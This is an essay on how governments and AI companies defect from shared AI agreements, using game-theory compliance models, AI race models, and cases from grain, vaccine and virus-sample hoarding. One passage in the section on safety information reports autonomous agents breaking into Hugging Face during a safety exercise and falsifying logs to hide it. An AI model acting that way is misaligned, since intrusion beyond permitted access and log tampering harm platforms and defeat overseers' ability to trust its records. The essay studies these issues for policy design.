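# How states and powerful actors defect from shared AI agreements, and how to design against it

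## What defection means, and which AI arrangements it could affect

In international relations, defection means acting against a commitment to other parties, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. Russia did so openly in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it announced that it would stop sharing information under the 2011 Vienna Document, through which governments across Europe and North America exchange information about their armed forces. War on the Rocks (2026) cites this as an example of how easily a state can drop a voluntary commitment. The Vienna Document sets no penalty for stopping, and Russia presumably valued wartime secrecy more than the goodwill of the other governments.

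Governments and AI companies now make commitments to one another about AI, and they can break them in three ways. Resource hoarding means withholding, seizing or stockpiling a resource that a party had agreed to share or keep available. Russia's step was of this kind, because it withheld information. Compliance evasion means appearing to keep a rule while breaking it or defeating its purpose. Russia would have done this if it had kept filing reports but left out some of its regiments. Institutional capture means gaining enough control over a shared body that it serves one party or industry instead of its mandate. A government that filled an inspectorate with loyalists would have captured it, and could then hoard or evade with little fear of a bad report.

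### What defection is not

A government can badly disappoint its partners without defecting. The United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that six countries signed in November 2026. Their absence weakens the declaration, but it isn't defection because they had promised nothing.

Lawful withdrawal is a harder case because it can do just as much damage. Analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that the US departures from the World Health Organization and from climate accords have undermined the existing institutions of international governance. They may be right, but a state that withdraws as its treaty allows, after the required notice period, has kept to the terms. It defects only if it fails to meet obligations it still had as a member, such as by leaving dues unpaid or dropping its duties during the notice period.

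A party may be willing to comply with an agreement but unable to. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn others about an accident it never hears of, and the other government could not tell its silence from concealment.

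Governments can also disagree honestly over what a rule means. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. If an officer approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds, that might satisfy one government but be unacceptable to the other, even though both are acting in good faith.

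These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Money and engineers help a party that lacks the means to comply, and clearer text helps parties that read a clause differently, but neither does much about a party that gains from cheating. A party that cheats also has an incentive to claim that it couldn't comply or that it read the clause differently in good faith, and these claims are more plausible when the commitment is vague.

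### Two simple models of why parties defect

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose states A and B promise to give each other a full account whenever one of their AI systems does serious damage. A full account exposes weaknesses and hints at what the system can do, so each state would like to receive the other's reports and keep its own to itself. In the table, the first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

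| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the promise, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. So whatever B does, A does better by breaking the promise. B faces the same numbers, so both break the promise and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Any other numbers in the same order would also make this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets the most by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, less if both keep it, less still if both break it, and the least by keeping it while the other breaks it.

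Trust would not prevent this failure in a single round of the game, because a state that was certain of its partner's honesty would still gain by cheating. Preventing it requires changing either the payoffs or the number of times the parties expect to meet.

The payoffs for cheating may also be lower than the table assumes. If each 5 were a 2, A would do best by keeping the promise as long as it expected B to do so. Theorists call this an assurance game, and here trust does solve the problem. Which game the US and China are playing probably depends on what they promise. As War on the Rocks observes, neither government wants an AI error to draw it into a war, so a promise to give honest warnings about accidents looks like an assurance game. Limits on building more capable systems look much more like the prisoner's dilemma. Chatham House's analysts describe the prize in the race to build them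 as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, and a state that believes this will place a very high value on being the only one to cheat.

With many parties, the temptation to defect takes the form economists call free-riding, which means enjoying a common benefit while others pay for it. For example, ten states might fund joint testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, with each state's contribution costing it 4 units and bringing 1 unit of safety to each of the ten. If all contribute, each receives 10, pays 4 and is left with 6. If one state stops, it receives 9 and pays nothing, while the other nine are left with 5 each. The state that stopped gains 3, but the group as a whole loses 6. If all ten stop, each gets zero. States have the same incentive to stop whenever a contribution costs more than it returns to the contributor but less than it brings to the whole group.

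A larger group makes the problem worse in two ways. One missing contribution among many is easy to overlook or excuse. And if the nine remaining contributors punish the free-rider by withholding their own contributions, they also hurt one another. They would have to exclude the free-rider from the benefit instead, and whether they can do that depends on what they are sharing.

### What there is to share

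Chips are the easiest AI resource to withhold because they are physical goods and work only for whoever has them. A supplier has most of its power before delivery. The US already uses this power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers may purchase under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. But the power weakens with use. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry.

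A data centre, by contrast, gives its holder control over other people's computing. Tenants can rent capacity from another continent, but the operator can disconnect them, and the governments with authority over the operator, the building or the chips can order it to. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Four days later Trump said that US companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad at all, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Neither step is hoarding as defined above, since the US had not agreed to share this capacity, but that distinction might matter little to a partner state whose hospitals or ministries relied on rented American computing.

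Model access means using a model that stays on its developer's machines by sending it requests over the internet. The developer can slow, restrict or end the service, and if it ends the service, the user has no copy of the model to run. Access matters to regulators as well as customers because outsiders need it to test a model. Chatham House's analysts note that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access agreements, so a developer that withdraws access also leaves regulators unable to examine its model for themselves.

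Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot be reliably recalled once someone else has a copy. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without permission, remove its safeguards or pass it on. A party that shares weights therefore gives up its leverage permanently. This is a large part of why verification is difficult in AI. According to the Chatham House analysis, China cannot accept terms that would let third parties see confidential weights and training processes.

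Safety information covers test results, discovered weaknesses and reports of accidents. Sharing it doesn't use it up, and once a government publishes it, nobody can stop free-riders from using it. But the party that knows first can keep it secret to repair its own systems before others do, exploit a weakness in theirs, or avoid embarrassment. VOA's article describes a recent case, first reported by Reuters, in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Any government whose networks such agents might reach next would want to know quickly, and would depend on a foreign company or a rival state to tell it.

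### The arrangements that exist in December 2026

The arrangement between the two leading AI powers is new and thin. Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi made the dialogue more regular at their Washington summit later that month. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two sides are to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November 2026, and use a separate channel for messages about incidents. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it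 is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

War on the Rocks classes all this as confidence-building, meaning voluntary measures like the Cold War hotline and the Vienna Document, and notes that there is no way to verify or enforce it. The American side seems content with that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said after the summit that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

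An outsider could easily check only one part of the September agreement, the date of the next exchange. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what these would be or when negotiations would start. The understanding on human control of military AI dates from the same meeting and is just as unclear. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the public knows of it through Bessent's television interview.

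The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more signatories and slightly more content. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company could refuse all outside testing by claiming that none was appropriate, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

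The United Nations has two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither can order a state to do anything. Chatham House's analysts say that because the UN usually decides by consensus, its texts tend to be limited to what the least willing member will accept. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, compare methods and run joint tests through their own international network. Participation is voluntary, and an institute that withheld an alarming result would not break any treaty.

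China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and membership open to any sovereign state. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. As of June 2026, the Chinese organisation scored one out of five. It had a name, a host city and a purpose, but nobody had settled who would fund it or who would make its decisions. Those two choices will also determine how much influence China has as host. The two UN bodies, scored together, got three points, as did the network of safety institutes.

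A high score on this scale does not mean an arrangement is binding. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are only recommendations, but they score four, the same as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty. Only the European Union's AI Act, a regional law that regulators can enforce with fines, gets a full score.

Domestic arrangements tend to be more exact. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an AI accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Although the second promise is only an aim, anyone can tell in February 2027 whether the companies did both. Hardly any of the international commitments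 could be checked this way.

Chatham House attributes this to neither leading power wanting to be bound. The US can regulate its own industry if it chooses and sees no reason to let others do so, and China will not open its models to inspection. Whatever the reason, a state can hardly defect from a promise to exchange views, so there is little direct evidence of defection from international AI agreements. Export controls on chips and laws such as the AI Act show how companies and governments behave when an AI rule goes against their interests. But each of those rules is backed by a single authority that can investigate and punish violations, which agreements between sovereign states usually lack. The better evidence of how states treat one another when sharing or honesty is against their interests is older and comes from other fields, including vaccines, food, oil and weapons inspection.

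## Working out who gains from defecting, and when

Drafters of an AI agreement should first estimate whether each party would gain by breaking it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, but governments and AI companies expect to deal with one another for years. A party that cheats now may lose the others' cooperation later, so it has to weigh the immediate gain against future losses. The payoffs in any real case are guesses, but the calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guesses the agreement depends on.

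### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose states A and B face the same choice every period, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both comply, 1 each if both cheat, 5 for cheating alone), and neither expects a last round. Suppose B complies until it discovers that A has cheated, and then never complies again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. It is the harshest response available within the game, so if it can't deter A, no milder one will.

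How much A minds losing later payoffs depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The discount factor measures what theorists call the shadow of the future, the weight that a party gives to later dealings. An endless stream of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − δ), so complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later period. A complies if

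3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the extra gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop from successful cheating to mutual cheating. If cheating yielded 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 6/8, or 0.75.

A low discount factor can reflect doubt that the agreement will last, as well as impatience. If A values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's but gives the agreement only an even chance of surviving each year, its effective factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, and it will cheat. An agreement is therefore more likely to fail if its parties expect it to. The temptation to cheat also grows when a government expects to lose office soon or a company is running out of money.

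### Late detection, patchy detection and lasting leads

So far B has responded after one period. If B needs four periods to discover the cheating, A collects 5 in each of them and 1 a period afterwards. It now complies only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ) + δ⁴/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.84. For a delay of k periods the condition is δᵏ ≥ 0.5. In other words, A must value a payoff at the moment when retaliation begins at half or more of the same payoff today. A state with a factor of 0.9 will still comply if detection takes six periods, but not if it takes seven.

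Detection may also depend on luck. Suppose that B catches a cheating A with probability d in each period. If V is the value to A of cheating until B catches it, then

V = 5 + δ[d/(1 − δ) + (1 − d)V],

because A gets 5 now and then faces either mutual cheating forever or the same gamble again. Complying is at least as good when V is no more than 3/(1 − δ), which works out as d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, d must be at least 0.11. A state that patient would comply even though a cheater would last nine periods on average.

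That encouraging result assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist George Downs warned that false alarms can set off a spiral of retaliation. If a false alarm ends the agreement with probability f in each honest period, honesty is worth less and the condition becomes d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. A false-alarm rate of 5% would raise the detection rate needed at δ = 0.9 from 11% to 21%. Downs preferred to demand more evidence before retaliating and to make the penalty heavier.

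AI adds a danger that tariffs and fishing quotas rarely pose, which is that cheating might win a lead nobody can take back. Let w be the probability that A wins such a lead before B can respond. If it does, A gets 5 in every later period, and if it doesn't, it gets 1. Complying pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[5w + (1 − w)]/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, w can be no higher than about 0.44. Above 0.5 no amount of patience suffices, because δ is always less than 1. Patience makes up for late or patchy detection because a patient state cares about future punishment. It can't make up for a lasting lead, because a patient state cares just as much about the future in which it enjoys that lead.

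The limit of 0.5 also assumes that a lead is worth no more per period than ordinary cheating. If a lead were worth 21 per period, a chance just over one in ten would tempt even the most patient state.

### Whether treaties need enforcement

These calculations assume that a state violates an agreement because it expects to gain. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that this is often wrong. They blamed violations mainly on vague treaty language, states' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and social and economic changes beyond governments' control. Scholars of this managerial school recommend better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They point out that states seem to keep most of their treaties although few treaties punish violations. They also doubt that punishment works, because only major powers can impose sanctions alone,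 retaliation tends to hurt compliant states as well as the violator, and a minor breach can lead to a long exchange of reprisals.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties but denied that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who hears few mistakes from her district's orchestras after a 75% cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they promise little.

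The board member failed to measure difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose measuring it by depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty and that have a discount factor of 0.95. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. To support a cut of 5%, each country need only threaten to suspend the treaty for two periods. A threat to suspend it forever supports a cut of at most about 37%. The figures depend on the payoffs chosen, but the pattern holds wherever temptation grows faster than benefit. Beyond some depth, losing the treaty is too small a penalty to deter cheating, and the parties need to add another.

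The US-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s fit this account. The first SALT agreement let both sides keep the land-based missile launchers they already had or were building. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. States made most of their cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging gases before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, although that agreement looks much deeper than the SALT agreements.

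Later arms treaties are harder to dismiss. The START treaty cut strategic warheads by 40% and the INF treaty eliminated the two sides' shorter- and intermediate-range missiles in Europe, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system, the baseline for measuring their depth, was disappearing. That is persuasive for START, which the two governments signed in July 1991, but less so for the INF treaty, which they signed in December 1987.

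Downs and two colleagues later tested for a statistical link between depth and enforcement by scoring fifty multilateral environmental agreements to which the United States was a party. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. The correlation between depth and the strength of enforcement was 0.74. This is good evidence that the two go together, though Downs called his measure of depth crude. It counted all the change in behaviour since each agreement's creation, including change that would have happened anyway. The correlation also does not show whether states add enforcement to deep agreements, as his theory predicts, or whether enforcement produced the change. Either way, it counts against the view that enforcement is irrelevant.

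The managerial account of motives also fails in some important cases. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan systematically broke limits on warships, and its cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%, which vague wording can't explain. The managerial school counts the control of oil pollution by tankers as a success, but even that involved a heavy penalty. Limits on discharges had little effect between 1954 and 1978, while compliance became almost perfect under a later rule that required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. The new rule made violations easier to see, but it also let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

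Downs adds that vagueness and incapacity are often choices. Negotiators leave a clause vague because they couldn't agree on a clear one, and capacity depends partly on how much a government spends on it. A government with no system for collecting reports of AI incidents may have decided not to build one. If other states respond by giving it money, they may teach everyone that non-compliance is profitable.

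The managerial remedies could still be enough for an AI agreement that resembles an assurance game, such as a promise to warn others honestly about accidents. A limit on training more capable models would be a much deeper commitment, and high compliance with shallow treaties is no reason to expect states to keep such a limit without enforcement.

### Who gains inside a state

Sometimes only part of a state gains from a violation. Downs and colleagues describe how, in trade, political leaders can benefit from protecting an industry during a recession even though consumers lose. Because leaders know this when they negotiate, they choose penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that cheating remains worthwhile when an interest group presses hard. Governments that depend on a few large AI companies have a similar reason to accept weak penalties.

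So a designer should run the calculation separately for the head of government, the ministry that carries out the agreement, and the companies it regulates, because their discount factors can differ widely. A ministry that expects to deal with its foreign counterparts for thirty years might have a discount factor near 1, while a company whose investors expect a leading model this year might behave as though its factor were below 0.5. If the company can cheat without its government's knowledge, the relevant discount factor is the company's.

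### Why patient states bargain harder

A long shadow of the future can help states cooperate, but Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that it can also delay cooperation. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and there are usually many that they would all prefer to none but rank differently. If the agreement is going to last, its terms matter for longer, so states have more reason to hold out for better ones.

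Suppose one draft is worth 4 a period to A and 2 to B, another draft reverses these values, and no agreement is worth 1 to each. A can accept the worse draft now and get 2 a period, or hold out for k periods, getting 1 while it waits and 4 a period afterwards if B gives in. If A were sure that B would eventually give in, holding out would be better when 1 + 3δᵏ > 2, or δᵏ > 1/3, where δ is A's discount factor. A would then wait up to four periods with a discount factor of 0.8, and up to 21 with a factor of 0.95. B can reason in the same way. Since neither knows the other's limit, both have a reason to bluff.

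The terms also affect enforcement, because the party with the worse deal has more reason to cheat and so needs closer watching. If cheating alone still yields 5 and mutual cheating yields 1, a party that gets 4 a period from the agreement will comply with a discount factor as low as 0.25, but a party that gets 2 needs at least 0.75.

Fearon suggested that this account may fit the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation, which focused on cheating. It may also partly explain why the United States and China have promised each other so little on AI. A treaty that fixed each country's share of the world's computing power might last for decades, so either government might hold out for a larger share. Negotiators could lower the stakes by letting the terms expire or be renegotiated after a few years. But the parties would then have less future cooperation to lose,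 so cheating would become more tempting.

### What models of an AI race assume about a lead

Researchers disagree about whether the race to build the most capable AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as one. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety while its rival races always loses. This result follows from leaving catastrophe out of the payoffs. The paper omits it on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI is a distant one.

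Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from a premise that supporters of racing share but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A race to build it could start a great-power war or end with nobody in control of the winning system. States that put survival first are therefore in an assurance game, in which each should prefer mutual restraint provided it can trust the other to hold back.

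Which of these descriptions fits depends on numbers, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show. Their two states each choose once between racing, which they assume carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing to make development as safe as possible. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it would take to build. The formulas then give these results, where the cost of losing control of AI is a multiple of what a safe win is worth:

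| Cost of losing control | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses if the other pauses, races if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

If winning brings only 70% of that advantage, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses but the other state races to catch up. Because the model has no later rounds, states cannot retaliate, yet restraint can still be in their interest. However, the model's "pause" is a safer form of development that one state still wins, so it offers little evidence about a freeze that would have to last.

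Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from an agreement already in force, which the parties would verify with tamper-resistant hardware on AI chips. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1, and the value of both catastrophe and losing the race at 0. Let U be the value of winning, p the probability that an open race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defection doesn't pay as long as

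U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, q has to stay below about 0.74. A state would need odds of nearly three to one before it defected. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would keep q close to one half, since the other side could start racing almost at once. If p exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U = 1.5, defection never pays however confident the defector is. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, which doesn't follow from its own condition.)

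The margin against defection is thinner than the original limit of 0.74 suggests. If U is 2, the limit on q drops to about 0.56, and a government that also put the risk of catastrophe at only 1% would defect for little better than even odds. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and that this makes defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3, for example, the original limit would fall to 0.68.

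The same condition also determines whether a leading state would join. Under the original numbers, a state with an 80% chance of winning would stay out, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the others offered it concessions.

Unlike these two models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) follows a race through time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, only keeping pace with safety research is stable. In a middle range, both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to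 the United States and China.

They then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a new model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains ground throughout this lag. Once its rival finds out, both race at full speed, so the gap never closes. In the middle range of risk, restraint can last only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. With the profit and discount figures from one of their examples and a constant level of risk, raising that level from 0.7 to 0.9 in their model's units roughly triples the critical lag. Letting outside evaluators see unreleased models would shorten the actual lag.

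The value of a lead differs between the models. In Aarne and Petrie's, winning is worth one and a half times as much as cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues', it can be worth everything, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, profits rise steadily with the size of the gap. In all of them, though, a lead lasts, because either the race ends with a winner or the rival can't close the gap while the leader keeps racing. None includes a laggard that catches up by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

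That assumption can determine whether the agreement holds. In the repeated game, say cheating wins a lead with probability w = 0.6 and the states have a discount factor of δ = 0.95. If the lead is permanent, δ(1 − w) is 0.38, below the required 0.5, and the agreement fails. If the lead lasts ten periods and mutual cheating follows, the left side becomes δ(1 − w + wδ¹⁰), which is about 0.72, and the agreement holds. A designer therefore needs an estimate of how long a rival would take to catch up after a secret training run, which these models can't provide because they take the catch-up time as given.

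## Recognising resource hoarding

A government can sign a sharing agreement in good faith and break it two years later because the resource has become scarce. The calculations above held the payoffs constant, but a shortage changes them. A government gives up little by sharing vaccines or chips when factories can make more than they sell, but when people at home are queuing for them, the gain from keeping them may exceed any penalty the other parties can threaten.

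Hoarding tends to build up in steps. It starts with a shortage or the fear of one, since buyers who expect a shortage order early and bring it forward. Some party must also control a bottleneck, a point in the supply chain that others can't easily get around, such as a factory or a port. That party's government then comes under pressure to serve its own people first, because foreigners who go without can't vote it out. The first export restriction takes supply off the world market and pushes prices up. Suppliers that had enough before now fear running short and impose their own restrictions, which makes the shortage worse.

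### Grain prices in 2007–08

The rice market went through all these steps even though world harvests had not failed. Other grains were becoming more expensive, and Asian governments feared that rice would too. India restricted exports of ordinary rice in October 2007, Vietnam and other exporters followed, and importers rushed to buy what was left.

Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, estimated how much of the price rise governments had caused. For each country they took the ratio of the domestic price to the world price. An export ban lowers this ratio by keeping grain at home, and an importing country can lower it by cutting tariffs. Between 2005 and 2008 the world average for rice, weighted by consumption, fell 46%, from 1.33 to 0.72.

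To estimate that drop's effect on the world price, they assumed that farmers could not grow much more at short notice, that stocks were too low to help, and that consumers everywhere respond to prices in the same way. Under these assumptions, government policies pushed the world price up by about the same 46%. The price rose by 127%, to 2.27 times its earlier level. Dividing 2.27 by 1.46 gives about 1.55, so other causes pushed it up by about 55%. The policies' share of the two increases is 46/(46 + 55), or about 45%. For wheat, whose price rose by 114%, the same method gives just under 30%.

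These figures include the effects of importers' tariff cuts as well as export bans. The data for developing countries were also less reliable for these years than for earlier ones. However, the method works best for small changes. If the ratio fell by 46% in every country, the world price would have to rise by 85% to leave domestic prices unchanged, so the true share for rice could be well above 45%.

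The policies raised the world price because people eat less only when domestic prices rise. If every government passes half of any increase on to consumers, the world price must rise twice as far before demand falls to match supply. Martin and Anderson compare this to a stadium crowd standing up, which improves nobody's view but blocks the view of anyone still seated.

Governments in Asia, however, held down domestic wheat prices much more successfully than those elsewhere, partly by shifting the shock onto other regions. Exporters as a group can also profit from a moderate restriction, because they sell what they still export at a higher price. Hoarding can therefore benefit the countries that do it, so an agreement can't rely on the parties discovering that it is futile.

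There is also evidence that governments copy each other's export restrictions. Giordani, Rocha and Ruta's *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy* found that a government was more likely to restrict exports of a food when a larger share of world trade in that food was already restricted. Large exporters reacted most strongly. The paper estimated that a 1% increase in global restrictions raised international food prices by 1.1% on average in 2008–10.

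Rich countries behaved better in 2008 than in the price spike of the 1970s. Their ratio for rice fell by 45% in 1974 but by only 8% in 2008. Between the two spikes, they accepted limits on tariffs and subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO), though its rules still did little to constrain export restrictions. Martin and Anderson would want more evidence before crediting those limits for the improvement. Rich countries' restraint also barely affected the price of rice, because they eat so little of the world's supply.

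### COVID-19 vaccines

Fear of a COVID-19 vaccine shortage began before there was a vaccine. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) counted advance orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved 51% of those doses.

COVAX, a programme led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, was meant to prevent this by buying doses for all its members and allocating them by population. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022.

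COVAX depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. In early 2021 the United States was giving its own manufacturers priority for vaccine materials, and the institute's chief executive publicly asked President Biden to allow some exports. The European Union began requiring export authorisations in January, after AstraZeneca told it to expect far fewer doses than planned, and in March Italy used the new rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. That same month India, where infections were surging, halted most exports, and it did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. It is hard to establish whether these governments were copying one another, since each could point to a shortage of its own.

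*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates the deaths caused by the vaccine shortfall, using a model of the epidemic fitted to deaths in 185 countries and territories. In low-income countries, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people. Hoarding can't account for all of these deaths, because some countries also lacked the clinics and staff to use the doses they received. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore et al., 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of hoarding. It models a fairer division of the available doses and finds that this would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

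Little of this was clearly defection. Rich states had promised COVAX money and later spare doses, but they had not promised to stop buying for themselves. India came closer to defection. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had told the UN in September 2020 that his country's vaccine production would help all humanity, and the Serum Institute had a contract to supply COVAX. But the government, which stopped the exports, was not a party to that contract. An AI agreement that relied on companies' promises to supply chips or models would have the same weakness.

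### Why a weaker state withheld virus samples

By early 2007 more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia then stopped sending samples of the virus to the WHO's network of laboratories, which needed them to track mutations and choose strains for vaccines. Countries had sent flu samples free of charge for decades. Indonesia objected after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its consent. In a pandemic, rich countries with advance orders would have received such vaccines first, and Indonesia might have been unable to buy any.

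It is debatable whether Indonesia broke a commitment. The legal scholar David Fidler (2008) found in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that the WHO's regulations did not clearly require states to share samples, as opposed to information. Sedyaningsih and other Indonesian health officials (2008) argued in *Towards Mutual Trust, Transparency and Equity in Virus Sharing Mechanism* that the network had committed the first breach by violating WHO guidance from 2005, which required a country's permission before its samples left the network.

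Indonesia had little power over vaccines, but vaccine makers needed its virus samples, and withholding them was one of the few ways to make the companies bargain. The tactic partly worked. In 2011 WHO members agreed that companies receiving samples would give something in return, the kind of arrangement the next section examines. A state with few chips might likewise withhold incident reports, or land and electricity for data centres, if it thought the benefits of a shared AI project were going elsewhere.

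### Telling hoarding from other restrictions

Restricting exports is defection only if the exporter had promised to share. Otherwise it is non-cooperation, even when it does as much harm as it did in the rice crisis. WTO rules on food give some indication of what governments accept as legitimate. Under these rules, countries can temporarily ban exports to relieve a critical shortage, but exporters should give notice where practicable and consult importers on request. Both duties apply to a developing country only if it is a net exporter of the food concerned. Four questions based on similar ideas can help to judge a restriction on AI resources.

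1. **Was there a commitment?** It should be a specific promise by the party that is now restricting supply. A speech about openness is too vague, and a company's contract doesn't bind its government.
2. **Does the restriction exceed its stated security purpose?** Compare the people it cuts off with those who could do the harm, and check whether they can get the same thing elsewhere.
3. **Is it temporary?** Look for an end date, or a condition that the other side could meet.
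4. **Were partners consulted?** A phone call after the order has taken effect doesn't count.

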